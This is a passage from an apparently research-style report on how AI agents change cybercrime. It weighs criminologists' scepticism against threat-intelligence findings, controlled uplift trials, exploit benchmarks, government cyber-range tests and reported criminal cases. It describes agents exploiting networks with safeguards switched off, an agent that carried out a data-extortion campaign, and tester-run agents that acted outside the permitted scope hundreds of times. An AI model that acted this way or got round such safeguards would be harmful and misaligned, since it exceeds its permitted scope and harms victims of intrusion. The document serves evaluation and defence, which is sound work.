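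The reply is persuasive for products that can be sold to many customers, such as phishing kits. It is less persuasive for new exploits, which lose value as more people use them and defenders notice. VulnCheck's figures for 2025 suggest that some gangs had working exploits that never reached the open market, and a gang that wrote its exploits with AI could keep them off the market too.

A bigger problem is that the study's last threads are from December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and well before the agent attacks of 2026. Those attacks include a campaign against more than 100 company websites, reported in IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026), and a theft of thousands of logins that was built and run in under six hours, reported in IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026). The study claims confidence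 only up to the end of 2025 and says a major innovation might break out in 2026.

Collier defended the findings at a London conference that spring, after the announcement of Mythos Preview. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, he said most forum members lacked the basic technical skills to use AI effectively for crime. He added that most of the coding in cybercrime is the routine administration any small start-up needs. Criminals can get help with that without a jailbreak, because the requests look innocent. At the same event, Adam Beaumont, interim director of AISI, described a model that had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which he estimated would take a skilled person 20 hours.

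Collier was describing what criminals had managed to do, and Beaumont what a model can do in a test. Beaumont's example still weakens Collier's point about skill. Forum members in 2024 had to know enough to notice when a chatbot's code was wrong. The overnight test by Anthropic's engineers suggests that users need less skill when an agent runs its own code and corrects its mistakes. Because they were professional engineers, their success is weak evidence of what a teenager on a forum could do, but better evidence of what an established gang with one or two competent programmers could do.

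### When the other limits get cheaper

Even if exploits were never the main limit on cybercrime, AI might ease the other limits. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that agents are improving at every phase of an attack and can link the phases. An agent can help with more of a gang's work than a tool that only writes exploits, because it can also research victims, answer messages and maintain servers.

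By Herley's arithmetic, if automation cut the cost of each attempt to a tenth, a criminal who needed one success in 20 to break even would need only one in 200. He could then choose targets by an outward sign that is 50 times as common among good targets as among other people, where before it had to be 500 times as common. Some attacks could also change category, because Herley's division between cheap mass attacks and expensive personal ones depended on the cost of human labor. Finding out a million dogs' names was absurd when a person had to do it, but a language model can read public profiles for very little.

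The research on boredom also supports this view. Collier and colleagues found that criminals generally hadn't automated their simple, repetitive work because they didn't know how. In their 2022 paper, Collier and Clayton add that the few who could automate it gained a huge advantage over their rivals and could recruit those rivals as affiliates. If AI agents now do this work reliably, one of the main limits on cybercrime that these researchers identified becomes much weaker.

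AI agents might also make trust less important. A criminal who buys access from an unknown broker on a forum risks paying a swindler or an undercover police officer. A criminal whose agents can do the broker's job has one fewer person to trust, and this is the main attraction of replacing a gang with agents.

Cheaper attacks do less to help criminals collect the money. If ten times as many criminals steal bank passwords and the number of money mules stays the same, most of the extra passwords will earn nothing. Some forum members discussed using faked images and video to pass identity checks when opening accounts, which could eventually ease the shortage of mules, but much of the talk about deepfakes in commercial fraud was speculation. Victims can run short too. Hughes and colleagues saw members complaining that the volume of fraud was using up the people who would still fall for it.

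The risk of arrest may even increase. Herley points out that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide and attract both defenders and competitors. Small offenders often escape because catching them would take more police resources than the case seems to merit, and an operator who uses agents to reach thousands of victims may lose that protection. Chatbot companies can also see what their customers ask for, which Hughes and colleagues regard as an opportunity for the police. That opportunity disappears when a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

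## The case that AI mainly speeds up skilled groups using known flaws

Some companies that investigate break-ins take a position between these two. They think AI already makes a real difference to attackers, but mostly to those who were already competent, and mostly through publicly known flaws. The main evidence for this view comes from Google's GTIG and Cisco's threat research group, Talos.

### Old methods, run faster

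Attackers mostly use language models as other people do, to look things up and troubleshoot, according to GTIG research from May quoted in KnowBe4's *Adversarial Use of AI is Evolving* (2026). In February, Google had described groups using AI to more quickly research targets and write the friendly messages that prepare victims for phishing.

GTIG's later examples involved much more automation, but the methods were still familiar. In one case, a criminal took under six hours to build and run an operation that stole thousands of logins. CyberInsider reports that GTIG saw nothing new in the hacking techniques and thought the case mattered because agents had combined them so quickly and with so little supervision. As of September, GTIG had not seen anyone use a system that finds an unknown flaw and exploits it against a real target without human help.

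AI can increase the damage from old methods by speeding them up. If a crew needs two days inside each victim's network and AI cuts that to one, the same people can attack twice as many companies, as long as their negotiators can keep up.

### Why a patch gives a model less to work out

A company that fixes a flaw has to publish the fix, which helps attackers as well as customers. In the Anthropic study *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Anyone can compare the program before and after the update and work out which mistake it corrects.

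In the clinic's X-ray software, an attacker looking for an unknown flaw would have to examine every page without knowing whether any contained a mistake. Once the patch is out, the main difference between the old and new versions may be a login check on a single page. The announcement may also give the flaw's type and severity. The attacker no longer has to find the unguarded page, but still has to work out how to use it.

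Writing exploits for known flaws used to be slow work for specialists. Xiao and colleagues note that WannaCry, ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-days (known flaws) took attackers a month or more to exploit. Language models read code and technical announcements quickly, so they could remove much of that delay.

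In Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), GTIG concluded in September that exploitation had grown through the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as quoted by Greig (2026) in *Google*. GTIG suggested that attackers may find it easier or more efficient to have models analyse patches, announcements and published demonstration code than to search for new flaws. In November it added that the source material for a patched flaw is finite, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. That article also describes a system that GTIG found running without human help, which fits GTIG's argument because it worked from patches.

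Exploiting a known flaw is also easier to budget for than searching for a new one. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD might have found nothing, but a gang that starts from a security patch knows that a flaw existed and roughly where it was. The gang may still fail, because many flaws are hard to exploit even for someone who understands them.

N-days become less useful to criminals each day as more targets install the patch. Zero-days also work against organisations that patch promptly, which is presumably why Cl0p uses them. But most organisations patch slowly enough that an exploit ready on the second day still has plenty of targets.

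Defenders who use AI to find flaws also add to the supply of n-days, because every flaw they find and patch stays open on systems whose owners don't update. Greig reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI found one of that year's flaws, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

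The BeyondTrust case shows how a researcher's discovery can help attackers, but it is weak evidence that the attackers used AI. Attackers were already fast before ChatGPT existed, and attacks on Log4j began within hours in 2021. GTIG says only that attackers may prefer to use models on n-days. Investigators can often date an attack, but they can seldom tell from an exploit whether a person or a model wrote it.

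### What Talos found in attackers' own files

AI coding tools record their users' requests, and some attackers leave these records where researchers can find them. Talos collected a large but unspecified number of them, along with the programs, notes and stolen data stored beside them. These files show what people did with AI rather than what they chose to tell each other on forums.

Talos sorted the activity into three categories:

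- **Writing malicious software.** The model does the programming for someone who wants an attack tool.
- **Running criminal operations on a larger scale.** One attacker's agent worked through a list of small apps inside the messaging service Telegram. From one of them it copied the details of more than 1,300 users.
- **Looking for vulnerabilities.** Many of these people wanted the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, and Talos often couldn't tell whether they had permission.

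In all three, Talos found that people's existing skill largely determined what they achieved. Beginners could produce working tools, but these did little and their owners couldn't improve them. Among the people looking for flaws, an apparently legitimate researcher catalogued more than 40 findings, each with its own evidence. A beginner who asked for serious flaws of every kind, without knowing where to look, was repeatedly disappointed. Hephaestus, at the other extreme, was a toolkit that ran intrusions unattended over several months and broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

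Most of the attackers whose skills Talos rated fell somewhere in between:

| What the person was doing | Skill, according to Talos | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building a tool to knock websites offline | Little understanding of programming | A basic working tool, followed by constant trouble; the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| Testing which of tens of millions of email addresses still worked | Intermediate to advanced at bulk mail; novice to intermediate at programming | A complete mailing system, with a fault that led Gmail to restrict its messages |
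| Stealing passwords and keys through the React flaw of December 2025 | Intermediate at running intrusions; novice to intermediate at programming | Data from 54 targets, out of a list of 9,180 |
| Testing Brazilian shopping and health care sites, perhaps with permission | Junior to intermediate in security; weaker at programming | About 1.9 million password guesses in one log, none successful |
| Mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers | Intermediate at running servers; novice to intermediate at programming | Up to 582 computers mining at once, and payments received |

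The React case fits the middle view most closely. The attacker used AI to turn public research and demonstration code into a system for collecting passwords on a large scale. Talos saw no sign of original vulnerability research. The system got data from only about 0.6 per cent of the targets on its list, but the list was long enough to make the attack worthwhile.

The mining case fits this view less well because the attacker got in by trying default and weak passwords, not by exploiting a flaw. Talos found AI in use across the attacker's servers but nothing linking it to the mining software. AI may therefore have contributed little to an operation that certainly earned money, as the criminologists would expect.

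The ratings also suggest that "skilled" should be defined more narrowly. The people behind the mailing system and the React thefts knew how to run their operations but were weak programmers, and AI did the programming for them. If that pattern is common, the people who gain most are those who know the criminal business, whether or not they can write an exploit. They include most ransomware affiliates and access brokers and far outnumber exploit writers, which makes the middle view less reassuring than it first sounds.

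Talos's evidence may miss the best groups, because attackers who leave their records exposed are probably more careless than average. Talos also judged people's skill partly from the same files that showed their results, so an attacker whose project went badly could look less skilled for that reason alone.

A bigger problem is that Talos's files show only how people did with AI. Measuring uplift, and who gained more of it, requires comparing those results with how the same people would have done without AI. Suppose AI takes an expert from 50 victims a month to 75, and a beginner from none to five. The expert gains more victims and still has far more in total, but the beginner can now do something they couldn't do before.

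### What would count against this view

The middle view is that AI mainly speeds up skilled groups and that these groups mainly use known flaws. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right.

If beginners regularly carried out attacks that were once beyond them, that would count against the claim that AI mainly helps skilled groups. Xiao and colleagues write that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and "with no specialized expertise". If that holds for criminals, prior skill should soon matter much less. But security researchers ran their tests, so the statement about expertise is partly an inference. Xiao and colleagues also point out that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take time and resources. Experienced criminals already know how to do this work.

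One of Talos's cases is harder to reconcile with the first claim. A Chinese-speaking user mostly supplied goals and occasional hints, while an AI assistant took more than 4,200 actions and found a way to watch recordings from live-camera services without paying. A later attempt to take over a server failed. Talos doesn't rate the user's skill, so the user may or may not have been a beginner.

The security company Forescout says experienced criminals now coach beginners in using AI for phishing, spreading infostealers and testing networks for weaknesses. If these beginners start to succeed, it will be hard to tell how much the models contributed. The clearest evidence against the first claim would be repeated break-ins at well-defended organisations by people with no experience and no coaching.

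The second claim would fail if criminals began to produce many zero-days. The exploit that Google reported in May is one case. Several dozen such exploits in a year, up from the nine that GTIG counted in 2025, would seriously weaken the middle view if there were evidence that models had found them.

Some early signs point in that direction. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, notes that zero-day exploitation had risen only slightly in 2026 before it jumped in August, although that count includes attacks by spies. Talos writes that its most sophisticated subjects were "assembling pipelines of zero-days to disclose or sell". This supports the claim that AI mainly helps skilled groups, but weakens the claim that they mainly use known flaws. Talos may be using "zero-day" loosely, though, and flaws that people disclose for a reward end up patched.

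The middle view could also overstate AI's effect. If skilled groups save time on routine tasks but don't attack more victims or earn more, the criminologists are right that something else was limiting the groups.

### Where the three views disagree

Like the first view, the middle view holds that writing exploits was a real obstacle and that models are removing it. It differs in treating exploits for known flaws as the most important, and this affects what defenders should do. Installing patches within a day or two would block most attacks on known flaws, but it wouldn't stop attacks on a flaw that only a gang's model had found, because no patch would exist.

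People who hold the middle view agree with the criminologists that criminals' methods are old and that beginners get little from AI. Hughes and colleagues also found that skilled forum members saved time with AI, though mainly on ordinary programming. GTIG and Talos see similar time savings in the attacks themselves and expect those savings to matter.

The evidence has to settle six questions:

1. **Who gains more from a strong model, beginners or experts?** The first view expects models to replace much of the expertise, while the middle view expects experts to stay ahead.
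2. **How much of a real attack can agents carry out alone?** Success on a simulated network doesn't show that an agent can get past people who are trying to stop it.
3. **Are attackers exploiting flaws faster than organisations repair them?** If they are, it also matters whether the increase comes from n-days, as GTIG argues, or from zero-days.
4. **Can criminals get strong models, and do they write better malware with them?** Free and leaked malware was already good enough for many gangs.
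5. **Does AI bring criminals more money?** The criminologists expect victims' refusal to pay and the difficulty of laundering to limit any increase.
6. **How much of the change is due to AI?** Attacks were already getting faster in some respects, as the automated hand-offs between access brokers and their customers show.

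## What controlled tests of models and people show

An experiment can compare people using AI with people working without it, which Talos's records did not allow. Researchers recruit volunteers, give AI to a random half of them and set everyone the same hacking tasks. They assign AI at random because people who choose to use it may already be more motivated or skilled than people who don't.

### A trial with 157 people

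*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, which the research institute RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Because AISI wanted to know about attackers below expert level, the 157 participants included novices as well as more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI, and half worked without it.

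Every participant faced three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. The tasks covered working through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They served as chatbots, giving advice while the participants did the work.

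On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced differences of that size.

A trial this small can easily miss a real effect. In an invented example, 12 of 40 novices finish the easiest chain without AI, and 19 of 40 finish it with AI. The gap is 17.5 percentage points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from minus 3.5 to plus 38.5. That result is consistent with AI making no difference and with AI more than doubling the novices' chance of finishing. The harder chains are even less informative because nearly everyone fails them, so they can't show which group is better.

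Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences weren't significant either, and they are harder to interpret because AI may have helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up. In that case, the novices who finished with AI would not be comparable to those who finished without it.

Aguirre and colleagues read the results as limited evidence that AI helps novices more. The help was strongest on the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without making them much better at the later steps. That would matter for the criminologists' argument, because many people leave cybercrime when they get bored or stuck. The results also count slightly against the middle view, which expects skilled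 people to gain most.

Safeguards also hindered half of the participants with AI, who had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those refused needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from 2025 chatbots with safeguards on. A criminal running an open-weight model today has a stronger tool and gets fewer refusals.

### The same challenges in 2026

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND's Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe giving the trial's challenges, soon after the trial, to a newer tool. They used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own programs, with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than 20 dollars. Participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers included no real knowledge of hacking in their instructions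 and intervened only when processes froze.

The models in the retest were newer than the earlier chatbots, and they did the work themselves instead of only giving advice. Because both things changed at once, the retest doesn't show how much each contributed. At least one model also built on progress that a different model had made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a warning about real systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after a break-in.

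RAND's researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that defeated both novices and technical users in 2025. This is a reasonable inference, but the researchers operated the agent themselves, and a novice might misjudge when it needed help. The retest better supports the claim that the trial's main result is out of date. Much stronger models have appeared since then, including Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

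### Professional testers with an agent

Penetration testers break into organisations' systems with permission and report the weaknesses they find, which makes their work the nearest legal equivalent to a ransomware affiliate's. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 testers in 20 pairs with similar experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code, and the other worked without AI. Claude Code ran on V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that rarely refuses requests during authorised testing.

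Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. Only its outer zone was reachable from outside, so getting any further meant first taking over a machine there. Experts checked each reported finding against the evidence and gave it between one point, for information with no demonstrated harm, and eight, for complete control of a machine. The researchers also ran the agent once without a human tester:

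| | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 26.75 on average | 65.95 on average | 76 |
| Confirmed findings | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Made a finding on an internal machine | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions against targets outside the permitted scope | 8 in total | 505 in total | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI had both more findings and a higher score, a result that would very rarely occur by chance. Serious findings accounted for more than three quarters of the gap in average scores. Still, the highest score, 158, went to a tester without AI. Testers without AI also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them rated high or critical.

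The agent alone scored higher than the average tester using it, but it did not get past the outer zone in its single run. Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together can go further than either can alone. One run is weak evidence for that, because seven of the 20 testers with AI also failed to get past the outer zone. An agent exactly as capable as a tester with AI would fail a single attempt about a third of the time.

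The testers still intervened often, 1,131 times in total, or an average of about 57 each. In nearly half of these interventions they told the agent what to do next, and in more than a fifth they restrained or stopped it. Attacks using the same model tended to follow similar paths unless a person redirected them. Defenders might be able to learn to recognise those paths, although Yu and colleagues did not test this.

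A legitimate tester whose agent acts outside the permitted scope, as happened 505 times, may break a contract or the law. That wouldn't trouble a criminal, but probing unnecessary machines also raises the chance of setting off an alarm. Four testers accounted for 87 per cent of these actions, so some people evidently controlled the agent much better than others.

These results look very different from RAND's, possibly because the studies were designed differently. Yu and colleagues studied people who could already do the job, gave them an agent, avoided most model refusals and counted partial progress, while RAND's main measure required a participant to finish an entire chain. The comparison doesn't settle whether beginners or experts gain more, but it shows that experienced people can gain a lot from a model that isn't among the strongest.

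A larger comparison also favored teams using AI, but other factors could more easily explain the result. In the NeuroGrid hacking competition, 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Teams chose whether to use agents, and those that set one up in advance may have been better prepared in other ways. Hack The Box, the training company that hosted the event, thinks the advantage depends on how well people direct agents and check their output.

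### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Testing models alone is cheaper than testing them with people, and researchers can repeat the tests with every new release. In a well-known early test in April 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities, and it exploited 87 per cent of them. Without the descriptions, it exploited 7 per cent. The other models they tried exploited none.

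Critics, including the security researcher Chris Rohlf, replied that exploits for many of these flaws were easy to find online and that the agent could search the web, so it might have been copying other people's work. Outsiders had trouble checking this because the team had not published its instructions to the model. Newer tests use far more flaws and do more to rule out copying, so the 2024 figures are now mainly of historical interest.

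*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is one of these newer tests. The group behind it includes staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although the academic members designed it. It contains 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, in the Linux operating system and in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must read a secret value that it can reach only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A second AI agent then reviews the whole attempt and rejects it if the first agent used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit, which is what critics suspected in 2024.

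In May 2026, with a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 per cent). Opus 4.6, the stronger of the two models in RAND's retest, succeeded on 15. So a model can solve every challenge in a test of ordinary attackers and still fail at nearly all serious exploit writing. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 achieved their results with standard protections switched off, and turning these on reduced the success rates substantially, though not to zero.

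ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives credit for partial progress because, as Anthropic explains, an input that triggers a flaw shows that an attacker can reach it, but not that they could do any harm with it. The benchmark divides the work into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes, and software checks each one. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the usual protections on, according to Epoch AI. In May, with occasional human hints, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 and reached the top level on 21 flaws, The Decoder reported. GPT-5.5 reached it on two. Without hints, Mythos Preview's average fell only to 9.55. However, all these exploits were for known flaws in one piece of software, and in a real browser another layer of protection would still confine the attacker's code.

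Discovery is harder to score than exploitation because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a program. *CyberGym* (2025) avoids this problem by using 1,507 flaws that people have already found and fixed, in 188 projects. In its main task, the agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Software then runs the input to check it. Because the agent is locating a flaw it knows exists, the task resembles an attack on an n-day more than a search for a new flaw. Harder versions withhold the description. Some agents also accidentally discovered a few flaws other than the ones they had been asked about.

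A follow-up, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), uses 920 cases to test whether agents can find a flaw, prove it and write the patch. Including the patch makes it a better test of what defenders need, but attackers don't need to write one.

More recent results suggest that some tests of these skills are becoming too easy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, averaged a 100 per cent success rate on short challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. But Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Attacking the best-defended organisations is presumably close to this level of difficulty.

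### Longer tasks, finished alone

AISI tracks models' progress in hacking by the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. This measure doesn't depend on any one benchmark's points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

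In November 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that this length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. That raises the implied growth from a little under threefold a year to almost sixfold, enough to go from 16 minutes to about an hour and a half in a year.

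Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks that AISI estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. No task in the set was longer than 12 hours, so AISI could no longer measure the model's limit.

Six long tasks are a weak basis for a growth rate, and AISI had few human timings for them. However, leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and others have found similar rates using different tasks. The research group METR's data on ordinary programming imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The AI safety research firm Lyptus, which tested ten security professionals, put the figure for hacking at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus's tasks may be no more representative of real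 attacks than AISI's, but the similar results make it unlikely that the trend comes from a quirk in one set of tasks.

A real intrusion is a chain of such tasks, and a mistake early on can ruin everything that follows. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to work through without help:

| Range | What the model faces | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, undefended company network, with a foothold already provided | Mythos Preview 6 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
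| Cooling Tower | Another small, undefended network, with a foothold already provided | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | The hardened network of an invented research company, with no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed attempts |

The results for the first two ranges date from May. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published the latest results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). SpecterOps, a security firm, helped build the Zero Energy range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The work took five months, and AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in the first round of tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

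Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, against 42.6 hours and 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest of the 12 attempts. AISI seems to have been most surprised that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

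This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent can carry out a difficult intrusion alone, but it has two weaknesses. All 12 successes were against the same network, and nobody knows how the models would do on another. AISI also made a mistake when setting up the range. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models started with more access to internal systems than intended, though without any login details. The test is therefore a poor guide to whether they could have broken in from outside. It is more relevant to an affiliate who has bought access from a broker, who also begins with a foothold.

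AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models, so a criminal with an ordinary account could not expect the same results. Criminals would have no refusals to get round with the best open-weight model, but it is less capable. AISI reports that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed its hardest range. If the gap between open and closed models stays at four to seven months, criminals could have a model as capable as Astra in the first half of 2027.

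### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody monitoring them. A human team might have noticed the intruder, cut off the machine it was using and changed the stolen passwords. AISI noted in July that models in its earlier ranges didn't even lose marks for setting off alerts, so they had no incentive to avoid detection.

Some evidence suggests that this omission matters a lot. In an experiment described in Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack, and the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the set-up. Alias Robotics sells defensive AI and has a commercial interest in this result, so the exact range deserves little weight, but a fall in the success rate is unsurprising.

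Irregular's results for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, are more useful because they compare it with other skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52 per cent of the evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51 per cent, even though Astra was clearly better at exploitation. If that pattern holds, each new generation of models may get much better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden. Well-monitored companies would have more time to adapt than the headline scores suggest. Many clinics and small firms have nobody monitoring their networks at night, so an undefended test range is quite realistic for them.

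Real networks are also larger and messier than Zero Energy, which had no cloud systems and no real users. Thesis9 points out that a bigger network takes longer to explore but offers more ways in. One of these is an employee who can be fooled by a phone call. Forgotten servers and undocumented changes might confuse a model that has only attacked tidy simulations, or they might make its attack easier.

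In a small test of this, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in the live cloud environment its staff use. It reports that every model found something worth fixing. One attack required five steps in sequence. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The exercise suggests that the skills from the ranges carry over to a working system, though it was meant to help defenders and doesn't show what an outsider could have done.

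None of these tests covers the parts of the crime that come before and after the intrusion. The laboratory chooses the target, so the model never has to work out which company would pay. The attempt ends when the model reaches the secret value, which is roughly where an extortion gang would start to negotiate. Failed attempts also have no consequences in a laboratory, so Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones look better there than they would to a gang. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about the first four measures of outpacing than about the fifth, money. Even its evidence on success rates applies only to targets without active defenders.

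### Why the scores may be too low

The tests can also underestimate models, mostly because researchers limit how much text a model can process. The limit is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens each and gives models a simple set of tools, so that it can compare new models fairly with old ones. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the measure no longer works. In the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Newer models gain the most from the extra tokens.

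Time limits can also make tests understate what models can do. ExploitGym stopped each attempt after two hours, and Mythos Preview used 102 minutes on average across all its tasks, so many of its failed attempts probably ran out of time. AISI describes its own results as a minimum, and says GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, might have done so with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

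Better tools can matter as much as a better model, as RAND found when it replaced chatbots with an agent, although the agent also used newer models. A criminal group that spends months building tools around one model could get better results from it than a laboratory that tests a new model every few weeks. A single large ransom would easily cover a hundred attempts on networks like Zero Energy, which would total about 17,000 dollars at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

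## What criminals have been caught doing with AI agents

The few criminal cases made public since August 2025 give a better idea than laboratory tests of how much of a crime AI agents now carry out. In a test, someone chooses the target for the agent, and the test ends before anyone demands money. For most of the criminal cases, the only source is a company that sells AI models or security products.

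### Seventeen victims in a month

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal gave the agent standing instructions, and it looked for weakly protected systems, collected passwords and broke into networks. It then sorted the stolen files, used victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data but did not encrypt it. Some demands exceeded 500,000 dollars.

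Anthropic runs the model, so it could examine the sessions, which are about as direct as evidence of AI use gets. It could see much less of what happened afterwards. A demand for half a million dollars doesn't mean the victim paid, and most ransomware victims don't.

Most unusually, the agent did work that gangs normally give to several people, such as reading stolen documents, judging what a victim can afford and writing the threats. The criminologists see this side of the business as the real limit, and the case suggests that agents can do some of it with less human labor, although the criminal still had to persuade victims to pay.

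### A new flaw that needed a password

The exploit that GTIG reported in May 2026 is the only one in these cases that targeted a flaw nobody else was known to have found. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known criminal groups had planned together to use it in a mass attack on users of a popular open-source, web-based program for managing computers. The exploit bypassed the program's two-factor authentication.

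The attackers would still have needed a valid username and password for every victim. Infostealers make these easy to buy, but the attack would have worked only against organisations whose passwords the groups already had or could get. An exploit that needs no password is worth far more.

The flaw resembles the missing check in the clinic's X-ray software, and models find this type of flaw more easily than crash-testing does. A developer had trusted something they shouldn't have when writing an exception into the login code, and the program ran exactly as written.

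GTIG inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained long, tutorial-style explanatory notes, very regular formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The score is the best clue, because a criminal has little reason to invent an official-looking rating for a private tool. GTIG had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, and did not think the model was Google's Gemini.

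The clues are stronger evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw. A person could have spotted the flaw and asked a model to write the exploit, and the code would probably look the same. Models are good at finding such flaws, which makes GTIG's conclusion more plausible but doesn't rule this out. A finished exploit also doesn't show how long the work took or how many attempts failed first.

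The exploit did no known harm. GTIG worked with the software's maker to get the flaw fixed and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The Next Web reported more firmly that the mass attack was prevented, and quoted Google's description of the group as having "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". If that description is right, the first criminals known to have got a zero-day exploit from AI already knew how to use one, as we would expect on the middle view.

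### Thousands of logins in under six hours

Mandiant traced the theft that GTIG described in September to an ordinary break-in to one organisation's cloud systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). From there, the criminal used AI agents to scan other organisations for weaknesses and collect logins. The agents corrected their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the first victim's computers, so it looked legitimate to outsiders.

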